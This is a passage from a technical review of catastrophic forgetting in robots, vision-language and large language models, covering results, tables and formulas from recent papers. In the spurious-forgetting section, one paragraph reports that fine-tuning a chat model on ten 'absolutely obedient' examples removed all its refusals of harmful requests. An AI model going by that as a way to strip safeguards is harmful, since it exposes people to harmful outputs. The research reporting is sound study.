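The robots also improved by 3 to 6 percentage points on related tasks they had never trained on. On libero-spatial, elastic weight consolidation lowered final success to 66.1%, because it slowed learning and there was almost no forgetting to prevent. Replaying stored demonstrations gave 80.2%, about the same as training without any method to prevent forgetting.

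Hu and colleagues then moved the camera, changed the lighting, shifted the robot's base, reordered the tasks, and tried two other robot models in different simulators. Forgetting stayed below 2 points in every test. In a longer run of 30 tasks, the robot still retained its skills well.

Next they changed one ingredient of the recipe at a time on libero-spatial.

| Version | Final success | Forgetting | Success on untrained tasks |
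| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original recipe | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |
| A network of 12 million weights | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |

The small network's forgetting score understates its collapse. Its success rate started at 66.8%, but its success on each new task had fallen by an average of 63 points before training on that task began. Training recovered little of this loss, so the network had little left to forget. The collapse resembles that of the unprotected NetHack agents.

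To explain the advantage of the large model, Hu and colleagues measured how much each new task interfered with earlier training:

interference = Σ f g² ÷ Σ g²

Here g is the new task's gradient for a weight, and f is the weight's importance to the pretraining tasks, scaled so that the network's most important weight has a value of 1. Interference is the average importance of the weights that the new task would change, with the largest changes counting most. For example, if a network has two weights with importances of 1 and 0.01, and the new task's gradients for them are 0.1 and 1, interference is 0.02. If the gradients are swapped, it is 0.99.

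Interference averaged 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because random directions overlap less in larger networks. But the two figures are hard to compare, because a single extremely important weight can lower the score for a whole network. The networks also differed in design and amount of pretraining. Size alone didn't prevent forgetting either, since the same large model forgot 40.9 points without LoRA.

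The LoRA result also has more than one possible explanation. Hu and colleagues tested a much less restrictive version of LoRA, with a rank of 512 instead of 32. Its changes to the weights were about as complex as those of full training, with average effective ranks of 303 and 325, yet it forgot only 0.6 points. They suggest that LoRA protects old skills by preventing a few layers from changing far more than the rest. But full training at the same learning rate also changed the weights about ten times as much overall, and it might have forgotten much less at a lower learning rate.

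The imitation result comes from a single setup with 432 demonstrations. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, Hu and colleagues didn't search for the settings that minimize forgetting at a given level of new-task success, so 78.7 points may overstate how much forgetting imitation necessarily causes.

### A sequence of tasks that reinforcement learning does forget

Luo, Wang and colleagues argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) that earlier tests were too easy, because a model may retain a task well if it saw similar material in pretraining or if the tasks in the sequence are alike. They trained Qwen3-VL models on five recent visual reasoning tasks, one after another, chosen partly because the models were unlikely to produce the correct answers before this training.

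The table gives results for the model with 4 billion weights. In each pair, the first score was measured just after training on the task and the second at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that adjusts its updates for whole responses instead of individual tokens.

| Task, in training order | GSPO | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical images | 69.3% → 58.4% | 74.2% → 52.1% |
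| Navigation | 85.9% → 43.2% | 72.8% → 5.7% |
| Geometry | 61.5% → 48.8% | 46.8% → 37.4% |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 87.8% → 83.3% | 85.5% → 71.8% |
| Financial charts | 46.0% | 34.6% |
| Average | 70.07% → 55.93% | 62.77% → 40.30% |

If we leave out the last task, as Hu and colleagues do, forgetting is 17.7 points for GSPO and 28.1 points for imitation. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting, but the runs differed in more than the training method. The imitation runs trained the model on answers alone, while the reinforcement learning runs had it write out its reasoning before answering.

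Navigation accounts for 60% of GSPO's losses, and Luo and colleagues' scoring probably exaggerates the change. The model got credit for a path only if every step was correct. On an eight-step path, a fall in accuracy from 98% to 90% per step would lower the score from 85% to 43%, almost exactly the drop they observed. The model was still better at all five tasks than before the sequence began, when its navigation score was 21%.

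Skills outside the training sequence fared worse. The model's average score on 11 measures from other visual tests fell from 59.5% to 50.9% with GSPO and to 44.9% with imitation.

### Why the KL divergence on old tasks matters

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how much performance on an old task can change:

change in average reward ≤ B × √(H × D ÷ 2)

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and H is the maximum number of tokens in a response. D is the average KL divergence per token between the old policy and the new one, measured on questions from the old task and on partial answers written by the old policy.

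The proof has three steps. First, the average reward can change by at most B times the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of responses. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, this difference is at most √(KL ÷ 2), where KL is the divergence for whole responses. Third, the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, which is H × D.

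With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 2,048 tokens, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 10 percentage points only if D is below about 0.00001. In practice a model could change far more than that without losing the skill, so a large divergence on old tasks doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything.

The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning compares the policy being trained with a reference policy on questions from the current task. During training on geometry, it discourages changes in how the model answers geometry questions, but it doesn't directly restrict changes in how it navigates. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with GRPO, the penalty raised final accuracy from 48.46% to 52.15% in the 4-billion-weight model but lowered it from 44.29% to 42.32% in the 2-billion-weight model. Luo and colleagues describe *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, as crediting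 this penalty for retention, but the models in that paper were trained without it.

The two papers may be compatible. A change on the new task can predict forgetting well if it usually comes with a change on old tasks, but it may not be reliable when the tasks are very different. Luo and colleagues don't report whether KL divergence on each new task would have predicted the losses in their sequence.

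### Continual Policy Optimization

Measuring KL divergence on old tasks requires questions from those tasks, which a developer may not have kept. Luo and colleagues' Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) estimates the divergence from changes in the weights instead. When these changes are small, the divergence is approximately their squared size, adjusted for each weight's importance, as in elastic weight consolidation. CPO avoids calculating importance by assuming that the weights that moved most during training on a task matter most to it.

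After each task, the method adds the 2.5% of weights in each part of the network that moved furthest to a protected set (10% in the smallest model). During later tasks it minimizes

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + (λ/n) × Σ |θₖ − θ̃ₖ|

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, the sum covers only the n protected weights, and θ̃ₖ is the value of weight k at the end of the previous task.

With CPO, the 4-billion-weight model averaged 69.73% just after each task and 67.32% at the end. Its final navigation score was 73.7%, compared with 43.2% for GSPO. When Luo and colleagues instead protected the same number of randomly chosen weights, the final average was 56.15%, so the choice of weights matters. Penalizing squared rather than absolute movement gave 57.36%. A squared penalty has almost no effect on very small movements, so many protected weights drifted slightly, while the absolute penalty kept most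 of them nearly still.

The mathematical argument for measuring a weight's importance by its movement assumes plain gradient descent. The experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's steps, so movement is less closely tied to importance in practice. CPO also worked less well in the 2-billion-weight model, where average accuracy fell from 65.34% to 53.82%. The 4-billion-weight model's average on the 11 other measures rose to 64.3%, but its score on a test of questions about real-world photographs fell from 68% to 49%.

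### Why the robot and visual reasoning results differ

Training all of a model's weights does not always cause serious forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues' language models forgot little under reinforcement learning, even though the changes to their weights had full rank, which LoRA would have prevented, and the learning rates were 2 to 10 times as high as Luo and colleagues'. LoRA may still help explain why Hu and colleagues' results differ from Luo and colleagues'. Hu and colleagues used LoRA and saw little forgetting until they removed it, while Luo and colleagues trained all the weights.

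The length of training explains less. Hu and colleagues' robots practised each libero-spatial task for 10,240 attempts and kept their skills over 30 tasks. Luo and colleagues trained their 8-billion-weight model for 400 steps on most tasks instead of 600, yet with GSPO it lost about as much as the 4-billion-weight model. The number of later tasks may matter more. The 4-billion-weight model's score on medical images fell by 1.5 points after one further task and by 10.9 after four, although the navigation score fell by 26 points after just one. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested their language models after training on a single new task, so they could have missed losses that build up over several tasks.

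Prior familiarity with the tasks probably contributes. Hu and colleagues first gave their robots some demonstrations, and they chose tasks at which the robots already had some success. The initial success rate on libero-spatial was 57%, so the closest perfect policy was at a distance of about 0.6. Luo and colleagues' model initially scored 21% on navigation, which gives a distance of 1.6. But the amount learned can't be the whole explanation, because success on libero-object rose by 38 points with only 1 point of forgetting.

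The libero-object tasks, though, are almost identical. In each one the robot must put a grocery item in a basket, and in each libero-spatial task it must move a black bowl to a plate. Tasks this similar interfere little with each other, and practising one may even rehearse the others. Luo and colleagues' tasks require outputs as different as a list of directions and the answer to a geometry problem. Some of Hu and colleagues' other tests were more varied and also showed almost no forgetting. In the one with taps, drawers and a coffee machine, however, success rose only from 19% to 30%, so the robot had less new skill to forget.

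Dissimilar tasks and training all the weights could together explain the gap, but neither team varied them separately. Luo and colleagues didn't try LoRA, and Hu and colleagues removed it only on libero-spatial. An agent that builds up a wide range of skills would face a sequence of tasks more like Luo and colleagues' than libero-spatial's five versions of moving a bowl, so the low forgetting on libero-spatial probably underestimates how much such an agent would forget.

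## How much large language models lose in post-training

Hu and colleagues' robot kept its skills in a network of 7 billion weights and lost them in one of 12 million, although the two networks differed in more than size. There are good reasons to expect large, broadly pretrained networks to forget less. A large network has more weights, so a new task can rely on ones that matter little to old tasks. Its gradients for unrelated tasks should also overlap less, as random directions do when there are more weights. Broad pretraining supplies features that many tasks can share, so learning a new task takes smaller changes to the weights.

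### Size and pretraining

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, 2022) pretrained image classifiers on about 14 million photographs, then trained them on two sets of five categories, one after the other. While learning the second set, a model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first, and a model with 86.7 million weights lost less than 0.5%. In earlier work, a network without pretraining had lost close to 40% on the same kind of task sequence.

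Larger pretrained networks forgot less than smaller ones, but size made little difference among networks trained from scratch. To check whether pretrained networks forgot less only because they learned the first task better, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped training them on that task early, so that both kinds of network reached the same accuracy. The pretrained networks still forgot less. In the larger pretrained networks, the internal representations of different categories overlapped less, which fits the earlier finding that overlapping features cause interference.

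*A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the loss on old text by 3.1 in a model with 160 million weights and by 0.10 in one with 12 billion. The first increase divides the probability of the correct next token by about 22, and the second lowers it by about 10%. The smaller models trained at higher learning rates, so size doesn't explain the whole gap. In a run at a fixed learning rate, forgetting in the largest model grew from 0.044 after 40 million tokens to 0.076 after 160 million.

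The benefit of size may depend on how a model is trained. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that longer training can cancel the benefit, and finds that it depends heavily on how much a network's internal features change during learning. Marek and colleagues compared models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss. The larger models forgot less, but replay reduced forgetting more than size did.

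There is some direct evidence that larger networks use their extra capacity. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained small image classifiers on one dataset and then another, and identified the hidden units that responded most strongly to each. Wider networks generally reused fewer units for the second dataset. The study examined how early training interferes with later learning, but less reuse should also protect what the network learned first.

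### How rare skills survive in larger models

Retention is a problem in pretraining too, because a model may go a long time without seeing an example of a rare task. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that larger models learn such tasks because they remember the last examples until the next ones arrive.

They start with a simplified network that has room for N features. Feature j of task k has a utility of

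u(k,j) = π(k) × λ(k,j)

where π(k) is the task's share of the training data and λ(k,j) is how much of the task the feature explains. The network with the lowest loss keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 92% of the data and a rare one 8%, and the successive features of each explain amounts in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The common task's features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature has 0.08. A network with room for three features spends all of them on the common task. If it has room for a fourth, it uses it for the rare one.

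This resembles the earlier rule for an agent of limited capacity, which ranks skills by p × g. But here the frequency is the task's share of current training, which is zero for an unused skill, no matter how likely the agent is to need it later.

Huang and colleagues tested retention by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the total number of examples the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. The researchers then pretrained language models of 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with examples of an invented task. Only the larger models learned the task when it was rare.

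They also measured whether the gradient from ordinary text pushed the weights along the invented task's gradient, looking only at the neurons most involved in that task. The cosine between two gradients is zero when they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.10 in a model of 20 million weights, varying widely from batch to batch, and almost exactly zero in a model of 1 billion weights.

The proposed explanation is that a large model learns the common tasks nearly completely, so it makes few errors on them, and their gradients are too weak to do much damage to other skills. Post-training is a harder test because it introduces material on which the model still makes many errors, which makes the gradients strong again. The experiments therefore explain how a skill survives between rare reminders in pretraining, but they don't establish that it would survive long training on new material without reminders.

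### Counting answers that turn from right to wrong

The broadest evidence comes from models that companies and research groups have released. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models, one from before a stage of further training and one from after it, on close to 100 sub-benchmarks.

One study compared answers question by question, because remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. It defined forgetting as the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before post-training and incorrectly afterwards, and backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right. When instruction tuning turned the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 into a chat assistant, its average score rose by about 2 points, the net result of 10.5% backward transfer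 and 8.5% forgetting.

Most of the questions were multiple choice, so some changes are luck. If a question has k options, and accuracy is a before training and b after it, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers lost by chance as

(1 − a) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − b)

The correction for chance multiplies the estimated share of answers that were lucky guesses before training by the probability of a wrong answer after training. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answer becomes right. The raw loss is 10 points. Lucky guesses made up an estimated 0.2 ÷ 3, or 6.7%, of the original answers, and 30% of those would now be wrong, so chance accounts for 2 points, leaving a loss of 8 points.

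The correction may be too small, because it assumes that a model is no more likely to miss a question it guessed at before than any other question. Suppose a model scores 80% before and after post-training, with exactly the same knowledge, and guesses afresh among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer. Three-quarters of its lucky guesses, or 5% of all answers, would become wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, so the model would appear to have forgotten 3.7% of the answers.

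Real models seem to guess more consistently than that. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-weight model that barely changed in its final training, had a forgetting score of only 1.3%. Harmon and colleagues also found the same overall pattern when they counted only questions on which repeated runs of a model agreed. Still, a score of 2% or 3% may reflect little real forgetting.

### Losses at each stage

The table gives the range of overall scores across the models at each stage, after the correction for guessing.

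| Stage | Answers lost | Answers gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Light reasoning training of a tuned model | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Heavy reasoning training of a tuned model | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Harmon and colleagues call a loss below 10% low and one between 10% and 20% moderate, and most of the models fall into these two groups. The 21.4% loss in the third row is from a mathematics model that often failed to follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. The other models in that row lost at most 9.3%.

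Instruction tuning caused the largest losses in culture and knowledge. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, lost 25.3% of its answers on culture and 20.6% on knowledge, but only 7.6% on the liberal arts and 5.9% on science and technology. The category names are easy to misread, because culture consists of two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, and knowledge includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Most of the questions on history, law and biology are in the categories with smaller losses.

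Larger models generally lost less. After instruction tuning, Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights lost 8.5%, 8.2%, 8.0% and 6.7% of all answers. The larger models knew more beforehand, so their advantage is clearer when the losses are given as shares of prior knowledge, which were about 17%, 14%, 11% and 9%. After further pretraining on code, the raw losses rose and then fell with size (6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4%), but as shares of prior knowledge they were about 13%, 13%, 11% and 9%.

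Harmon and colleagues estimate that the smallest code model had the knowledge to answer 50.9% of the questions at the start, 48.2% after pretraining on code and 40.4% after instruction tuning. For the largest, the figures were 74.6%, 72.2% and 71.2%. General-purpose Qwen models, which went straight to instruction tuning, had slightly more knowledge afterward than before. So losses depend on the order and content of the training stages as well as model size, and they need not add up at a fixed rate.

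Heavy reasoning training gave the most varied results. One model of 32 billion weights, trained on a broad mix of problems, lost 2.9% of its answers, while two models trained on reasoning about code lost 17.7% and 14.9%. The largest loss, 28.8%, was in OpenMath2, a Llama model trained on mathematics. However, its listed starting scores match those of the untuned Llama 3.1, so it may belong among the models trained from a base. Breadth of training data seems to help, but these models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate its effect. Harmon and colleagues found no consistent difference between reinforcement learning and imitation, but for the same reason, this is only weak evidence against the advantage of reinforcement learning in controlled experiments.

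Some of the measured losses came from the form of the answer. Code models sometimes gave a number when the question asked for a letter, or put a correct answer inside a Python program. When Harmon and colleagues tested base models without first showing them example questions, the code models seemed to have forgotten far more. They therefore included examples for base models and used another language model to check for correct answers that their software had missed. This reduced the most extreme scores but left the trends unchanged.

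### Averaging old and new weights

If the old model still has the lost skills, a developer might hope to get them back by merging it with the new one:

θ = αθ_old + (1 − α)θ_new

When α is 0.2, each merged weight lies a fifth of the way from its new value back to its old one. The merged model is not guaranteed to work well, because loss can be high between two models that each have low loss. This becomes more likely as the two models' weights grow further apart.

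Harmon and colleagues measured that distance relative to the size of the original weights. It was 1.8% for the first OpenThinker, a reasoning model, and merging slightly improved its overall performance. For OpenThinker3 it was about 20%, and the merged model often repeated words or strings of numbers without reaching an answer. For the 7-billion-weight code model it was 87%, and the merged model did worse on many tests than either of the models combined to make it. Harmon and colleagues conclude that merging doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, though they merged only two models at a time, while other researchers often combine eight or more.

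### What accuracy tests miss

A model can keep its knowledge and still become less useful. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides abilities into three groups. The first is what a model can do when prompted well, which includes knowledge, reasoning and performance in other languages. The second is what it does by default, such as when it refuses and how long its answers are. The third is how reliably it carries out instructions, which includes output formats, tool use and keeping track of a conversation. The full suite draws on 28 existing benchmarks.

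Thede and colleagues took seven chat models with 4 to 80 billion weights and trained them further on legal or medical material. They used two methods, instruction tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Under matched training conditions, scores fell by an average of 12.7% with instruction tuning and 2.7% with DPO. These are relative changes, so a fall from 50 points to 45 counts as 10%. Applying DPO after instruction tuning also restored some of the lost performance.

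The table shows how instruction tuning on legal material changed four abilities in each family of models.

| Ability | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covering the relevant information | −0.9% | −18.5% | −14.1% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −39.3% | −35.8% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −6.9% | −46.5% | −41.3% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −2.9% | −13.5% |

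Performance in other languages fell most in the Llama models, by as much as 29.4%. Scores for knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly because of losses in mathematics and code, and stayed stable in Qwen. A standard test can miss such changes entirely. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on general knowledge and on following instructions, but 16.4% lower on the multilingual tests.

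Some of these changes are new habits rather than lost skills. For example, a lawyer may prefer short answers without bullet points, and a model trained on such answers learns to write that way. CapTrack counts the 54.9% fall in Gemma's willingness to attempt tasks with missing information as a loss, but declining such a task is sometimes right. The drops in other languages and in mathematics are better evidence that abilities weakened.

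Unlike Harmon and colleagues, Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size. They trained every model with the same settings, which may have caused less forgetting at some sizes than at others, and their largest Qwen model had a different design from the rest. Replacing the legal examples with general ones didn't reliably reduce forgetting, since it helped some abilities and hurt others.

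### Why some earlier studies found heavy forgetting

Several earlier studies reported much larger losses. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 7 billion weights on a series of tasks. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, scores on a broad test of knowledge dropped by about 10%, and the larger models forgot more.

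The training recipe probably explains much of the difference. In continual fine-tuning experiments, a model typically trains on one narrow task after another, with no further practice on the earlier tasks. Developers of released models usually train on broad mixtures, which rehearse many old skills, even if unintentionally. They also test their models before release and can discard bad runs, so released models are a favourable sample. OpenMath2 and the code models trained on narrow material and had some of the largest losses in Harmon and colleagues' study, which is consistent with this explanation.

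Size may contribute too, since Harmon and colleagues' models went up to 32 billion weights. The finding that larger models forgot more could partly reflect their higher starting scores, so it may not contradict this. On four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, a small model that starts at 28% can lose only about 3 points, while a larger one that starts at 50% can lose 25.

The choice of measure works in the opposite direction, because counting individual answers, as Harmon and colleagues do, should find more forgetting than comparing average scores. But their careful prompting removes apparent losses that a simpler test would count. They cite another fine-tuning study, in which Jiang and colleagues (2024) attributed the decline mainly to a weaker ability to follow instructions. A model with that problem can fail a knowledge test without having lost the knowledge.

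### What the comparisons leave open

Like any test score, these counts don't show whether a skill is hidden or erased, as Harmon and colleagues acknowledge. The gains are ambiguous too, since instruction tuning may only make existing knowledge easier to reach. A loss of 8% therefore estimates how much behaviour changed, and the share of skills the model would have to relearn could be much smaller.

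The tests also provide little evidence about long tasks. Harmon and colleagues' benchmarks consist of separate questions, while an agent that repairs software or researches a subject may need to take hundreds of actions that depend on one another. CapTrack comes closer because it includes tool use and conversations. Tool use was mostly stable, but it fell by 7.2% in the Llama models after instruction tuning, mainly because of failures in multi-turn exchanges. Small losses on single steps can also add up over a long task, as in the navigation example, and a test of separate questions would not measure this.

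## Skills that vanish from behaviour but remain in the weights

A network can fail every test of a skill while its weights still hold most of what the skill requires. Each layer computes a list of values for every input, called its representation of that input, and the output layer turns the last representation into an answer. A change in any layer can make the answer wrong.

New training can hide an old skill in at least three ways. It can change the output layer so that it no longer fits representations that are still informative. It can make the network treat a prompt as a different task, so that an agent runs a web search when it should write a database query. Or it can shift all the representations in the same direction, which biases every answer but preserves the differences between the representations.

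### Linear probes

Researchers usually look for a hidden skill with a linear probe. They freeze the network and train a new output layer on labelled examples of the old task. If the new layer does well, the network's representations still contain the information it needed.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. Suppose new training only shuffled the order of the values that feed the output layer. The old output weights would no longer match those values, so the network would fail the old task without having lost any information. A probe would learn the new order and restore the score.

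In 2020, Ramasesh and colleagues found evidence that a network can retain what it learned about a task even when its accuracy on that task falls. In their experiments, training on a second task cut accuracy on the first from 77–87% to 48–59%. They then trained a linear model on the networks' internal values. For two network designs, the linear model's accuracy on the first task was within about one percentage point of the network's accuracy before forgetting.

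Davari and colleagues trained networks on ten tasks, one after another, each with ten categories of small photographs. The table tracks accuracy on the first task.

| Network | Just after the first task | After all ten tasks | Probe after all ten tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| Four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
| Deeper | 82.9% | 19.8% | 67.9% |
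| Standard, with replay of 20 images per category | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

A wider network forgets as much as a standard one on the ordinary test, but the probe recovers more information from it. The advantage of replay shrinks from 40 points on the ordinary test to 11 with the probe. In a shorter experiment with two tasks, ordinary accuracy fell from about 85% to 64%. The accuracy of a probe on the last block of layers fell by only 6 points, and that of probes on the first two blocks rose by about 1.

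A new output layer can restore much of a network's accuracy on a task even after it has fallen to zero. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero, and a new output layer brought it back to 41.5%. Random guessing would have scored above zero, so the network was probably assigning every old image to one of the newer categories. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says such findings suggest that interference may not be a fundamental obstacle, but don't settle the matter.

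### Why a successful probe doesn't prove retention

A probe is trained on the old task, so it may learn the task itself from general features such as edges and textures. Researchers can check this by probing a network that never had the skill.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, trained a network on 19 image tasks in turn, then trained control networks on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after the main network had learned a task, a probe for that task was 12 to 23 percentage points more accurate on the main network than on the control. By the end of the sequence, the advantage had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points for the nine tasks they checked, too little to distinguish reliably from zero. The other tasks also taught nearly everything the probe could still read.

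Hess and colleagues therefore measure forgetting relative to what the network gained from the task:

relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy at the end) ÷ (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose a probe scores 70% before the network trains on a task, 85% just after, and 71% at the end. The 14-point drop understates the forgetting, because the network has lost 14 of the 15 points it gained, or 93%. Measured as a share of the gain, the representations lost about as much as the outputs did, except on the first few tasks. The network learned general features from those tasks and kept using them in later ones.

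This loss also slowed the growth of general ability. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and trained one probe on all the copies together. On a task none of the copies had seen, the gain after the first task was 27.4%, compared with 9.3% for the single network that kept training.

Research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge, uses a similar control. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with ten classifiers trained from scratch without the category to be removed. Several unlearning methods cut accuracy on that category to zero, but the unlearned classifiers' representations of its images still differed from those of the ten classifiers by more than the ten differed from each other.

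Some information seems to survive in rearranged form. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a linear map from the new representations to the old ones restored most of the accuracy of old-task probes. The recovery was incomplete under every training method but one, which suggests that some information was lost. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), an image-classification transformer's old features stayed active but weakened as it learned new tasks. A new output layer can amplify a weak feature, but only while the feature still stands out from the rest.

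### When the network does the wrong task

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so if a new prompt brings back an old ability, the ability was almost certainly still in them. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit inference of which task a prompt calls for. They recovered lost abilities by making prompts look less like the fine-tuning data, such as by translating them into another language. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) likewise concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer of new behaviour over intact abilities.

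Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named this phenomenon "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They distinguish a model's underlying knowledge from its task alignment, meaning its ability to apply that knowledge to the task at hand. Forgetting is spurious when the model loses only the alignment.

To test whether forgotten knowledge remains in the weights, Zheng and colleagues trained a language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the final stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then took copies of the model from throughout training, retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from those first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and the copy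 from the end of training recovered to about 96%.

This design largely avoids the problem with probes. The biographies are random, so the model can't infer one person's birthday from another's. Retraining could restore its ability to answer questions, but couldn't supply the answers to the test.

During those first 150 steps, the weights changed in nearly the same directions as when the model first learned to answer questions, so the new training seems to have undone that learning. The layers nearest the input mattered most, unlike in the image classifiers. Freezing them raised accuracy from 11% to 44%, while other methods that used no stored data reached at most 22%.

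Zheng and colleagues also report results for a released model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training it on ten refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model that had never learned to refuse might also learn such a simple behaviour from ten examples.

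### A collapse that partly reverses itself

In all of these experiments, researchers had to intervene to bring the skill back. But *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where forgotten facts return while the network trains only on new ones.

The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. Each biography gave six facts, such as a hometown and an employer. They randomly split the possible answers into two halves and used one half for A's biographies and the other for B's. Once the network knew every fact, they trained it on 500 new people whose answers came from B's half.

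Recall of B's facts barely changed at first. Recall of A's facts fell to 53% by step 30, climbed back to 93% as the network learned the new facts, and then slowly declined to 75%. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

In a version of the transformer without feed-forward layers, recall of A fell further, to 12%, but for 86% of A's facts the network still ranked the right answer above every other answer from A's half. Suppose the right answer, Boston, scores 8, the next-best city in its half scores 3, and the best city in the other half scores 2. If training adds 7 points to every city in the other half, the best of them scores 9 and outranks Boston, though Boston still scores well above the other cities in its own half. If the added amount later shrinks to 2 points, Boston ranks first again.

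### Why all the old facts move together

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with an associative memory, a simple network that maps keys to values. The key stands for the question, such as one about a certain person's hometown, and the value is the answer. Each key is

k = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e

All facts share the vector μ, while each fact has its own random vector e. In the biographies, μ comes from the common wording of sentences such as "The hometown of [name] is". Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap between any two keys is about α.

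The network multiplies the key, k, by a table of weights, W₁, to get a representation, h = W₁k. It then normalizes h to a fixed length and uses a second table, W₂, to turn the result into a score for each possible answer.

Training on n new facts changes W₁, which also moves the representation of every old fact. By the same logic as the gradient formula for interference, the rate of movement is

dh(old)/dt = −(1/n) × Σ (k(new) · k(old)) × δ(new) ≈ −α × δ̄

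Here δ(new) is the gradient of a new fact's loss with respect to its representation, and δ̄ is its average over the new facts. The approximation holds because every overlap is about α. All the old representations therefore move in the same direction at the same speed.

The average δ̄ is large only if the new facts push the network's answers in the same direction. At first, the network spreads its answers for new people over both halves. All the right answers are in B's half, so every new fact pushes the network's answers towards that half. When the right answers come from both halves, these pushes mostly cancel.

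The shared movement is also much faster than the learning of individual facts. The part that the new facts have in common enters every representation with a weight of α, while the error on a single fact enters that fact's representation with a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. Palit and colleagues used an α of 0.5 and 128 new facts, so the shared part had 64 times the weight.

### Why normalization reverses the shift

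If a fact's representation consists of a part specific to that fact, with length 1, and a perpendicular shift shared with other facts, with length s, then rescaling the whole to length 1 shrinks the specific part to length 1/√(1 + s²). This is 0.71 when s is 1 and 0.32 when s is 3, so a larger shared shift leaves a smaller fact-specific part.

Early in training on the new facts, the individual parts of their representations point to wrong answers. Shrinking these parts lowers the loss, so training enlarges the shift that shrinks them. Once the network has learned the new facts, these parts point to the right answers, and shrinking them raises the loss. Training then reduces the shift, which also makes the old facts accessible again.

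The equation for the length of the shift captures both effects:

ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ₁ − sγ₂) ÷ (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of values in a representation, and σ is the length of the individual part. The margins γ₁ and γ₂ measure how strongly the shared direction and the individual parts, respectively, favour the right answers for the new facts over the network's current predictions. Only the bracket can be negative, so its sign determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

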